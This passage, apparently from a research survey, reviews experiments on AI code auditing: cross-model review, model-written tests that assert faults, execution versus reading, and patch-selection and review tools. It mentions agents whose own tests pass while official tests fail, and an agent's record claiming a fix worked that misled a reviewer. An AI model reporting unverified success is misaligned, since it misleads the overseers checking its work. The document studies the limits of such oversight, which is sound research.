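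The 14-point gain could come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer rather than from its being a different model. It found 64 errors on its own, while Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29. Replacing a weak second review with a strong one raises coverage even if both reviewers have the same blind spots. To show a benefit from model difference, the mixed pair also has to beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song made that comparison on the 29 pieces for which no review had failed. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The 4-point difference is not statistically significant (95% interval −2 to 10), so the experiment is compatible with a small benefit from model difference or with none.

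There are further reasons for caution. An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, partly by comparing the review's wording with Korean descriptions of the errors. Many of Claude's reviews in the main run were in English, so the matcher may have undercounted the errors they found. The raw output of the Claude reviews no longer exists, and Song treats the records of those reviews as unverified. On the ten pieces of code, which are most relevant here, Claude had the best combined score for precision and recall even though it was reviewing its own work.

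Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, ran a larger experiment on code alone, using faults a model had made naturally. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to short Python problems, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden suite. The auditor saw the task, the visible tests and the code, but could not run anything.

A single reading by an auditor from another company caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings would have caught about 60% if they had been independent, but they caught 30.0% and also flagged 16.0% of a set of correct programs. Twenty readings spread over three model families caught 48.2% of the faulty programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. Forty readings by six families still missed 32 of the 110 faulty programs.

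Dong's results also show that a difference in how models report faults can easily be mistaken for a difference in which faults they find. When only findings graded as blocking counted, a stronger model from the author's own company had a recall 26 points lower than the outside auditor's. When every finding counted, it caught 59.1% of faults and the outside auditor 34.5%, though it also flagged more correct code. The same-company model had found many of the faults but graded them as minor. Recall also rose without a change of model when one added sentence told the outside auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover. This raised its recall by 31 points and its false alarms by 21.

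Smaller comparisons have produced conflicting results on how much different models complement each other. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code changes. None of them found anything in 19 of the changes, and adding a second model mostly added false alarms. *QuiLL* (2025) found that models tended to detect the same real vulnerabilities, and that some vulnerabilities went undetected by all of them. But *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each model caught some vulnerabilities that others missed. The same was true of copies of one model saved at different stages of training, which suggests that part of this variation has little to do with who built the model.

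### Rules that are not in the code

Dong examined the 57 faults that no auditor from three model families had flagged. Two models used as raters judged that in 44 of these, the task description did not settle which output the hidden tests expected. That figure is tentative, because the raters judged the faults after the results were known and one of them was the agent that had run the study. Still, it suggests that many shared misses come from missing information, which a better reader could not supply. Some apparent misses may also not be real. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of models reviewing hardware designs, reports that unaudited simulation results had created an apparent blind spot where none existed.

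Zietsman (2026) set out to test missing information directly, in three small experiments with five planted bugs each. In the first, the bugs were textbook mistakes such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all five in every run. In the second, the code broke conventions of a particular trade. Claude found three of the bugs in all five runs and a fourth in four runs. It never found the fifth, in a function that interpolates interest rates linearly where bond markets use logarithms. In all five runs it raised a different concern and called the function correct.

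The third experiment used four reviewing tools, two of them built on Anthropic models. Each tool reviewed every function five times without being given the rule. The table shows the number of runs in which each tool found the bug.

| Rule the code breaks | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for natural gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
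| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel rule result is the strongest evidence in this experiment for using a different model. The bug swapped the two reserve times, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Claude's reviews described these as the official values in all five runs, while Gemini recalled the correct values and caught the swap every time. Using a different model didn't help with the medical rule that codes describing the external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis, which all 20 reviews missed.

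Zietsman also wrote executable checks for each function, and they caught all the bugs. As Zietsman acknowledges, this is weak evidence of how well such checks work in practice, because Zietsman knew where the bugs were and aimed the checks at them. Someone who didn't know the medical rule would not have written the test for it. The experiment also doesn't show that catching the bugs required running the code. In a first attempt at the second experiment, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove those comments to test review without a specification. A sentence stating the rule may therefore be enough for a reviewer that only reads the code, although a test has the advantage of giving the same verdict every time.

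### What a different model adds

The experiments support auditing with a different model if it is about as strong as the one it replaces. A weak model chosen only because it is different is probably a poor choice. A different model's errors are usually less correlated with those of the model that wrote the code, and it may know a rule that that model does not. But the benefit is moderate. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, mixing models achieved less than half of the possible gain, and in Song's the benefit was too small to distinguish from the effect of a stronger reviewer.

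Adding models also adds disagreement, with no reliable way to settle it. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A code audit that pools every reviewer's findings has the same problem, which shows up as many false alarms.

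Running the code can settle some of these disagreements, and *RTLReviewBench* recommends simulation for those between hardware reviewers. But running the code or adding a third model is unlikely to supply a rule that both reviewers lack, such as the one on medical codes. That rule has to come from the coding guidelines or from someone who knows them.

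## Experiments on tests written by the model that wrote the code

A test can supply a rule that two reviewers lack, if the test's writer knew the rule. The writer is often a model, and sometimes the same model that wrote the code. In that case, it is unclear how independent a check running the test provides.

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, divides a test into a prefix, which sets up the inputs and makes the call, and an oracle, which checks the result. The model writes both, and if it takes the expected result from the code, the test only compares the program with itself.

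### How a fault becomes an assertion

The `StringUtils.equals` method in the Java library Commons Lang should compare the characters in two pieces of text, whether each is stored in a `String`, a `StringBuilder` or another type of text object. A faulty version called the first object's own `equals` method instead. For a `String`, that method returns true only if the other object is also a `String`, so the faulty version treated "abc" in a `String` as different from "abc" in a `StringBuilder`.

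*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) uses this fault to show how a model comes to write a test that protects a bug. The prompt contains the faulty method and a request for unit tests. The model picks an input that triggers the fault, "abc" in both types. The test also needs an expected value, and the code is the prompt's most detailed account of the method's behaviour. The code returns false for this input, so the model asserts false. The test passes, and it will fail if anyone repairs the method.

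The model misread the code in the Django case, but here it read the code correctly and predicted the right output. Running the code therefore produces the output the model expected and reveals no problem.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for this effect in the probabilities that models assign to tests. A model reads and writes text in fragments called tokens. For a test T of |T| tokens and a prompt C, their score is the average log-probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

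S(T, C) = (1/|T|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Three open models scored how likely they found tests written by other developers' models, with a score closer to zero meaning a more likely test. With the faulty code in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3's scores averaged −1.21 for tests that assert the fault and −1.30 for tests that reveal it. With the repaired code in the prompt, the averages were −1.31 and −1.23, so the tests that reveal the fault became more likely than those that assert it. Qwen3-Coder-Plus showed the same reversal, and GPT-OSS-120B showed it by a very small margin. The tests were the same both times, so the code in the prompt must account for the change.

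### What it costs to read the code first

*On the risk of coding before testing* measures the loss on faults that models made themselves. Five models, among them GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python exercises (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench). Three rules then determined which faults entered the experiment:

- The solution had to return a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's own tests. Solutions that crashed did not qualify.
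- It could fail no more than half of those tests.
- If several solutions to a task qualified, only the one that failed the fewest tests stayed in.

The rules favour subtle faults that only a correct oracle can catch, so detection rates for ordinary faults are probably higher than those below.

In one workflow, the conversation contained the task, the faulty solution presented as the model's own answer, and then a request for tests. In the other, a fresh session contained only the task description. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

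To get this benefit, a fresh session must also leave out the faulty code. When a new session included both the code and the description, detection was 13 points lower on average than with the description alone, about the same loss as in the long conversation. Providing only the code lowered detection by another 2 points, a difference that was not significant for any model. The models seem to have made little use of the description once they could see the code.

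The problem also occurs when the model didn't write the code. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, on 318 faulty methods from real bugs in 17 open-source Java projects. Given the faulty code, a model wrote on average 138 tests that asserted the fault and 104 that revealed it. Given the repaired code, the averages were 16 and 304. The comparison shows how much of the problem comes from the faulty code in the prompt, although an auditor wouldn't have the repaired version.

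This problem differs from the shared blind spots in the last section, because the second model would still pick up the fault from reading the first one's program even if the two had no weakness in common. In the formula for the joint miss rate, it belongs to the third term, which covers mistakes that carry over from one check to the next. Switching to another company's model for the tests therefore does little to prevent it if that model reads the code first.

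A stronger model may not help much either. In Zhao and colleagues' data, models that wrote a larger share of revealing tests from repaired code also tended to write a larger share of fault-asserting tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.72). Following code closely is useful when the code is right. Newer models might be better at noticing when it is wrong, but the trend among these 11 models gives no reason to count on it.

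In *On the risk of coding before testing*, three prompting strategies made little difference. Models summarised the code before testing it, reasoned step by step, or wrote tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. With each strategy, fault detection remained 13 to 16 points lower than with tests written from the description alone. The third strategy nearly doubled the number of tests Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, from 4,374 to 7,789, but those tests still found fewer faults.

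Tests from almost every combination of model and strategy executed more than 90% of the lines, so differences in coverage don't explain the gap. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most, which suggests that their expected values were better.

### When a test has to pass

Many test generators run each new test and, if it fails, have the model revise it until it passes. This is a reasonable way to remove broken tests if the code is correct, but if the code is faulty, it also removes the tests that found the fault.

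Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what this does in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They took 145 merged pull requests and planted small faults in the new code, such as a reversed comparison or a changed constant. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write a test exposing it when shown the faulty function next to the original. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty code without the original, and up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed.

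Between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest either passed on both versions or failed on both.

In SciPy, for example, one planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that it should. A person would probably have asked why the default settings didn't work.

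The gap between the two percentages partly reflects the acceptance rule. A test was accepted only if it passed on the faulty code, so an accepted test either expects the faulty behavior or misses it. The tests that revealed faults were still failing when the turns ran out. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them for the analysis, but an ordinary generator would have discarded them. The faults were also artificial, and many of the ones the tests revealed were obvious. For these reasons, the ratio does not measure the model's judgment alone.

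Repairing tests can do harm even when the aim is only to get them running. Zhao and colleagues sent tests that failed to execute back to the model with the error message, for three rounds. When the prompt included the faulty code, this added an average of 32 tests that asserted the faulty behavior and only 18 that revealed the fault.

The acceptance rule may also help to explain the much lower detection rate in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026). That study collected 6,066 faults made by the same five models as in *On the risk of coding before testing*. Model-written tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. Both studies used the same test generator, but Hamidi and colleagues ran it in its default configuration, while *On the risk of coding before testing* restricted its repair step to compilation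 errors so that the model would not adjust its assertions. Hamidi and colleagues also chose harder faults, each triggered by at most a quarter of the available tests, so the repair step probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Fault-enforcing tests tend to stay in a project. Charoosaei and colleagues carried theirs forward through the later pull requests, and 83% to 91% still enforced the fault at the end. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% to 8% of the Qiskit and pandas cases. A later auditor who relies on the test suite to learn what the code should do will find tests that require the fault. An agent's own tests can mislead it in the same way, because they may all pass while the official tests fail.

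### Inputs that never reach the fault

A test with a correct expected value still misses a fault if its input doesn't trigger it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, examined LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems whose tests combine generated inputs with outputs from a correct program. They took model-written solutions that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a contest site with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

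Ma and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to tests that mirror the mistakes models typically make. Model errors cluster much more tightly than human errors, and tests built from model-generated data missed human faults far more often than model faults. Even so, when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its own solutions passed easily, and on problems from the contest site AtCoder they did substantially better on these tests than on the official ones. The LeetCode result is the more direct evidence about model-written code, and it shows that these tests miss many faults.

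Writing more tests of the same kind has a limited effect. Suppose each test has an average chance p of exposing a given fault, and the tests' successes have an average correlation ρ. The formula for effective votes applies to tests as well as to judges. However many tests there are, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, so the chance of exposing the fault levels off at about

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

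For example, with p = 5%, 50 independent tests would expose the fault 92% of the time, while 50 tests correlated at ρ = 0.05 would expose it about 52% of the time. Adding more correlated tests would never raise that rate above 64%. Ma and colleagues found a similar plateau for randomly generated inputs, which caught 83% of wrong AtCoder submissions after 100 tests.

### A result in favour of model-written tests

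Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite finding in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*. Tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of 29 historical bugs in Python projects (69%), while the existing human-written tests detected 5 (17.2%).

This comparison between human and model testers is not fair, because the model's prompts drew on a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, while people wrote the human tests before the bug was known or without reference to it. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a direct comparison would need human testers with the same information. Their study includes eight functions for which a researcher and the model worked from the same material, but it reports fault detection only for the 29 historical bugs.

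The choice of bugs probably also puts the human tests at a disadvantage. A bug usually enters a project's history because the existing tests missed it, so those tests were likely to score badly on it.

The result is still useful for a narrower purpose, because once someone has found and fixed a fault, a model can often write a test that will catch it if it returns. Such a test confirms a known fault, and even with the patch available the model's tests missed 9 of the 29 bugs. The finding also fits the other experiments. Zhao and colleagues' models wrote nearly three times as many revealing tests when they saw the repaired code, and a model could expose every fault in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment by comparing two versions. Models can write good tests when they have reliable information about the correct behaviour, which an auditor looking for unknown faults usually lacks.

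### Writing tests from a specification

The simplest remedy is to write the tests before the code, or at least to hide the code from whoever writes the tests. The rise from 14% to 25% is the main evidence for this. The description doesn't have to be very good. *On the risk of coding before testing* also used deliberately vague or degraded descriptions of the MBPP exercises, and tests written from these alone still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code.

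But even then, three quarters of the faults went undetected. Results from Hamidi and colleagues suggest that writing the right expected value is hard in itself. The researchers gave a model test inputs known to trigger a fault and had it write new assertions from the task description, without seeing the code. In the best case, which was faults in GPT-5-mini's code on BigCodeBench, detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. The original tests had triggered 77% of those faults, so the new assertions detected little more than a third of the triggered faults.

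That was also far above the average. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, mean detection rose from about 2% to 8% in one set of test suites. It didn't change in two other sets, which the researchers had selected by different criteria. This is hard to explain, because better assertions should have helped there too.

Because much code has no written specification, Zhao and colleagues had the model describe what a method was meant to do, then gave it that description instead of the code when it wrote the tests. The table shows the average results for this approach and several alternatives. Every prompt also included the method's signature and parts of the surrounding class.

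| Material in the prompt | Tests asserting the fault | Tests revealing the fault | Methods with a revealing test (of 318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Faulty code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 174 | 138 | 54 |
| Faulty code and a generated description | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Neither code nor description | 64 | 95 | 55 |
| Generated description only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
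| Description generated after a search for bugs | 87 | 230 | 87 |

Models found faults in more methods when they saw no method body than when they saw the faulty one, though many of the tests written without the body also failed on the correct code. Adding a description helped little while the code stayed in the prompt. Telling the model to look for bugs while showing it the code produced more tests that revealed faults, but also the most tests that asserted the faulty behavior.

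The last row has the best result because the search for bugs often corrected the description. One faulty method inserted tooltip text into a web page without escaping it (neutralising characters that have a special meaning in HTML). According to an ordinary generated description, the text should already be escaped when the method receives it, which made escaping the caller's responsibility. Three of the tests based on this description asserted the faulty behaviour as correct, and none revealed the fault. After a search for bugs, the description said that the method itself escapes the text, and five tests revealed the fault.

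Two readers checked all 318 such descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged that 198 stated the correct behaviour and 48 preserved the fault. Tests exposed the fault in only 80 of those 198 cases. The bugs come from a public collection that researchers have used for years, so some models may have memorised the fixes. The method might recover the intended behaviour less often on private code.

It also produces many false alarms. With the best descriptions, about 5% of the tests revealed the fault and 18% failed on both the faulty and the correct version. So only about one in five failing tests pointed to the real fault, and someone would have to work out which ones.

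### Properties and reference programs

Property-based testing replaces individual expected values with a rule that should hold for every input. A tool then generates inputs, as a fuzzer does, and looks for one that breaks the rule. For `StringUtils.equals`, a suitable rule is that converting both texts to `String` before comparing them must not change the result. The faulty method breaks this rule when given a `String` and a `StringBuilder` with the same characters.

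The tester no longer has to work out an answer for each input, so it has one less chance to copy a wrong answer from the code. But the rule can still be too weak or wrong. Another natural rule for this method is that swapping the two texts must not change the result. The faulty version satisfies this rule, because it returns false in either order when comparing "abc" in the two types. None of the experiments described so far measured how often a model chooses a rule that catches the fault.

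Differential testing runs the same inputs through two programs and looks for different outputs, using the second program as the oracle. Ma and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They measured how often a set of 50 tests for an AtCoder problem rejected every known wrong submission. This happened for 11% of the problems when the model wrote both inputs and outputs, and for 23% when a correct program produced the outputs. The two methods also chose their inputs differently, so the use of a correct program may not explain the whole improvement.

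On a newer set of problems, tests with random inputs and reference outputs rejected every wrong submission for 17% of the problems. This rose to 33% when a model produced the inputs after studying correct and incorrect solutions that people had submitted.

An audit rarely has a known-correct program to compare against. Chu and colleagues describe two substitutes. One system runs its tests on two related libraries, fastjson2 and fastjson, and another compares the program with model-generated variants. Related libraries may share inherited faults, and the variants may share faults that come from the model, like the circle fault in Ron and colleagues' experiment. An earlier version of the program is easier to obtain, but comparing against it shows only what changed, and someone still has to decide which version is right.

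### Measuring a test suite with mutants

Mutation testing measures how sensitive a test suite is to changes in the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small alteration, and runs the tests on them. A test kills one of these mutants if its outcome differs from its outcome on the original program. The mutation score is

killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

A low mutation score means that much of the code could change without any test failing. A high score is harder to interpret because mutants are compared with the current program, not its intended behavior. The test asserting that "abc" differs from "abc" raises the score by killing any mutant that returns true for that input, including one identical to the repaired method.

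Hamidi and colleagues found that the mutation score can reveal little about faults in model-written code. They assembled small test suites that matched the full pool of tests on mutation score, statements executed or branches taken. The mutation-based suites triggered 32% of the faults, the statement-based ones 33% and the branch-based ones 39%, but each kind detected only 1% to 2%.

Surviving mutants are more useful for showing where auditors should look. Charoosaei and colleagues found that the existing tests missed 41% of the usable mutants in SciPy's changed code, 46% in Qiskit's and 84% in the part of pandas they studied. Some of those mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test could catch them. But a model shown both versions wrote tests that exposed 41% of the survivors in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% of those in pandas. Much of the changed code therefore had no test that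 would have caught a simple mistake.

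## Experiments that give execution to a model or withhold it

The most direct test of whether execution helps would have one auditor examine the same code twice, first only reading it and then also able to run it, and count the real faults and false alarms each time. Most similar experiments either study a different task, such as repair, or change something else along with execution.

### Repairing bugs with and without execution

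*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and varied how much code it could run. The study used 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a real GitHub issue and the project's code and must write a patch. Official tests decide whether the patch resolves the issue. Three agents attempted every task under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts: no execution, a budget of one test run, a budget of three, a prompt to consider the cost of each run, and unlimited execution. The table shows how many tasks out of 100 were solved with no execution and with unlimited execution. Lite and Verified are two subsets of SWE-bench.

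| Agent and model | Subset | No execution | Unlimited execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, the average gap is 1.25 percentage points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. But with 100 tasks in each row, the experiment could easily miss a gain of a few points. Lin and colleagues counted two conditions as equivalent if a formal test showed that they differed by less than 5 points. Only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, passed that test.

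The ban also did not fully prevent execution. It relied on a prompt instruction and missing dependencies, and Claude Code still got a usable pass or fail from a test about 0.4 times per task. When Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked, Claude Code solved 63, compared with 67 under unlimited execution. The data are therefore compatible with a benefit of around 4 points or with no benefit.

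Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens without execution. An auditor could use the saved tokens for a second reading of the code.

The agents' own tests often passed on tasks that the agents failed, which helps explain why execution changed so little. Claude Code ran tests after its first edit in 80 failed tasks, and at least one test run passed in 65 of them (81%). For Codex, this happened in all 52 such tasks. The Claude Code group seems to include some tasks that it solved in one of the two conditions, so its true share may be slightly lower.

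The agents could infer very little from a passing test run, because runs passed about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Claude Code's test runs passed 49% of the time on tasks it solved and 41% on tasks it failed. Codex's passed 52% of the time on solved tasks and 56% on failed ones. Like other inputs that models choose, these tests probably left out the cases that the patches had missed.

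These results are only weak evidence about audits, because a model gets much more help in repair than in an audit. The issue report establishes that a fault exists and usually describes the symptom. On the tasks they solved in both conditions, the commercial agents edited a correct file more than 95% of the time, whether or not they could run code. An auditor has no issue report, and a crash may be the first sign of a fault. Repair scores also don't count false alarms, which confirmation should help with most. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of bug fixing and suggest that execution may matter more for some security vulnerabilities.

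### How far careful reading can go

If execution adds little in some settings, one reason may be that models can read code more carefully than they usually do. The template that exposed the Django name mix-up is the main evidence. Ugare and Chandra call the completed template a certificate. For a pair of patches, the agent has to fill in:

- the test-based definition of equivalent patches
- premises stating what each patch changes and what the relevant tests check
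- for every test, a claim that it will pass or fail under each patch, supported by a trace through the code
- a counterexample, if the outcomes differ
- a conclusion that follows from the definition.

With this method, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8% on 170 pairs of patches chosen to be hard to tell apart. The average number of steps rose from 10 to 28.

The published rates imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. With the template, the model wrongly called 7 equivalent pairs different, down from 22, and missed 12 real differences, down from 15. The template therefore had roughly the same effect on this model as confirmation does, removing most of the false alarms but few of the misses. The remaining misses typically came from code paths the agent had not followed or assertions it had overlooked.

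In another experiment, the model compared 200 patches by a coding agent with known correct patches. Half of the agent's patches were correct. Opus 4.5 reached 93.0% with the template and 87.0% without it. The 93.0% is higher than the earlier 88.8%, likely because the researchers sampled these patches at random instead of selecting difficult pairs. Access to the tests doesn't explain the difference, since the model could read the test code in both experiments.

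Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of the remaining errors. The agent sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it. It guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from function names when the source was unavailable. It also sometimes noticed a real difference but dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. Running the tests would have settled all of these cases, because the test results define the right answer, but an auditor rarely has a test that already exposes the fault.

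The gain from the template may not carry over to harder cases. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the template on newer patches without giving the model a correct patch. On 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 68.8% of the time with the template and 69.5% without it. On 200 patches from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, it was right 69.0% of the time with the template and 65.5% without it. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little, but a ten-point gain should have been visible on at least one benchmark.

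He and colleagues also built a stricter version, in which a conventional program rejects a verdict unless the model has cited code for each required step. This version raised the accuracy of GLM-5, a weaker model, from 54.7% to 63.0% on SWE-bench-Live. Opus 4.8 reached only 70.8%, and He and colleagues do not claim that its gain is a real effect. With every method they tried, the strongest model misjudged at least 29% of the patches, even though it could read the tests that determined the correct answer.

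### Choosing among patches by tests or by reading

An older experiment compared tests and reading as ways to pick the best of several patches. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had an agent write 26 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 34.4% of the tasks with a single attempt. At least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of the tasks, so no method of choosing among them could solve more than that.

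For the test-based method, a separately trained model wrote new tests, and the project's existing tests served as a filter. The score of patch k was

test score(k) = number of new tests that k passes, if no other patch does better on the existing tests; otherwise 0

For the reading-based method, another trained model read the issue, the patch and the full record of the agent's work, then judged whether the attempt was correct. Its score came from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

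reading score(k) = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

As the number of patches grew, choosing by tests levelled off at 43.7% and choosing by reading at 42.8%. A combined method reached 51.0% by keeping only the patches with the highest reading scores and then adding the two scores together.

Because the reading score lies between 0 and 1 and the test score is a whole number, the reading score mostly breaks ties among the patches that remain. Suppose two of them pass eight tests each, with reading scores of 0.3 and 0.9, and a third passes six tests with a reading score of 0.95. Their totals are 8.3, 8.9 and 6.95, so the second patch wins.

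The test-based method struggled because, for most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. Many tests never reproduced the bug, and many others failed even on the correct solution. For a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were harmful because they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

The reading-based method relied heavily on the agent's record of its own work. When Jain and colleagues removed that record and left only the patch, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. The record helped on average, but it could also mislead. In one failed attempt, the parts that most influenced the model included the agent's claim that its fix worked. A reviewer can thus pick up an author's false belief from the record as well as from faulty code.

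The two methods were about equally good alone and better together, as the theory predicts for checks that tend to fail on different cases. Adding the project's existing tests to reading raised the result from 42.9% to 47.4%, which was more than half of the combined method's gain over reading. The new tests supplied the rest. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of execution, because the two scorers used models of different sizes, with different training and inputs. Choosing the best of 26 patches is also easier than auditing one, because the scorer never has to decide whether the best patch is good enough.

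Researchers have since continued to look for ways to score patches without executing them. Ugare and Chandra describe SWE-RM, a 2025 model trained to approximate test outcomes. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a model instead writes a list of criteria for the task, and the patches are scored against it. The paper describes a trade-off similar to the one Jain and colleagues found: tests can be brittle and distinguish between few patches, while a scorer that only reads the code may respond to style instead of function.

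### Code reviewers with more tools

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of an OpenAI code reviewer, using human ratings of their comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained specifically for review did better still.

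This is the right task, but OpenAI added repository access and execution together, so either could explain the improvement. Reading more files can remove false alarms without running anything. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a case where one reviewer flagged a possible crash when a product was missing. A separate file, which an additional reviewer could read, showed that the app already handled this. But in Ugare and Chandra's experiment with 200 patches, letting Opus 4.5 explore the repository raised its accuracy by only one point over a single prompt containing the patches. How much repository access helps probably depends on whether the answer lies outside the changed code.

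GitHub's figures also roughly show how much additional reading helps. At a budget of $3 per review, two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup. In a separate comparison of its product tiers, GitHub estimated that eight reviewers with another model checking their findings caught 67% of issues. Four reviewers whose findings went to a vote caught 57%, at about one fortieth of the cost.

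By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

Those figures show that many comments were useful, but they say nothing about the faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to avoid false alarms. It wanted comments with a high value of

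P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, if catching a fault is worth 100 units, checking a comment subtracts 10 and a false alarm subtracts another 20, then a comment with a 30% chance of being right has an expected value of 6, and one with a 20% chance has a value of −6. A reviewer that comments only when the expected value is positive would withhold the second kind, and so miss the one in five that are real faults. If execution could show with near certainty which of these suspicions were real, the reviewer could report them. Confirmation can therefore raise recall as well as precision in a system tuned this way.

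Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the reviewer could do. They tested it on faults in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewing model had flagged and people had confirmed. As the reasoning budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Codex and the reviewer were the same underlying model, so a shared blind spot could explain this, but the faults in Codex's code may also have been harder to find. The test also can't detect the worst shared blind spots, because a fault that every model reviewer misses never enters the test set.

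Newer results on security review leave the role of execution just as unclear. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best model, Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and all eight missed 23 of them. They then tried two security-focused harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions:

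- OpenAI's Codex Security, which they ran as a static scan of the change, lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing.
- Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost.

Prompts and budgets changed along with the tools, so neither result measures the effect of execution.

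The kind of mistake these models made does suggest a use for execution. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a vulnerable file but described the wrong mechanism. One change to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, left it with a pointer to memory it had already freed. Four models reported a memory leak instead, and the GPT models reported a logic error. A sanitizer could have distinguished a leak from a use of freed memory, given an input that reached the faulty code. Someone would still have to find that input, and a model looking for the wrong fault might not find it.

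### Giving one reviewer different evidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, came closer to isolating what execution contributes by keeping the reviewing model fixed and changing the evidence it received. The reviewer had to accept or reject each of GPT-5.4's 154 attempts at SWE-bench tasks, or answer that it was uncertain. 101 of the attempts were faulty according to the official tests, most often because the patch left something out.

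One patch was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false in one kind of database query. It checked whether the value was in the pair `(True, False)`. In Python, the integer 1 equals `True`, so 1 still got through. The agent had edited the right place and added a test, so the patch looked complete to a reader.

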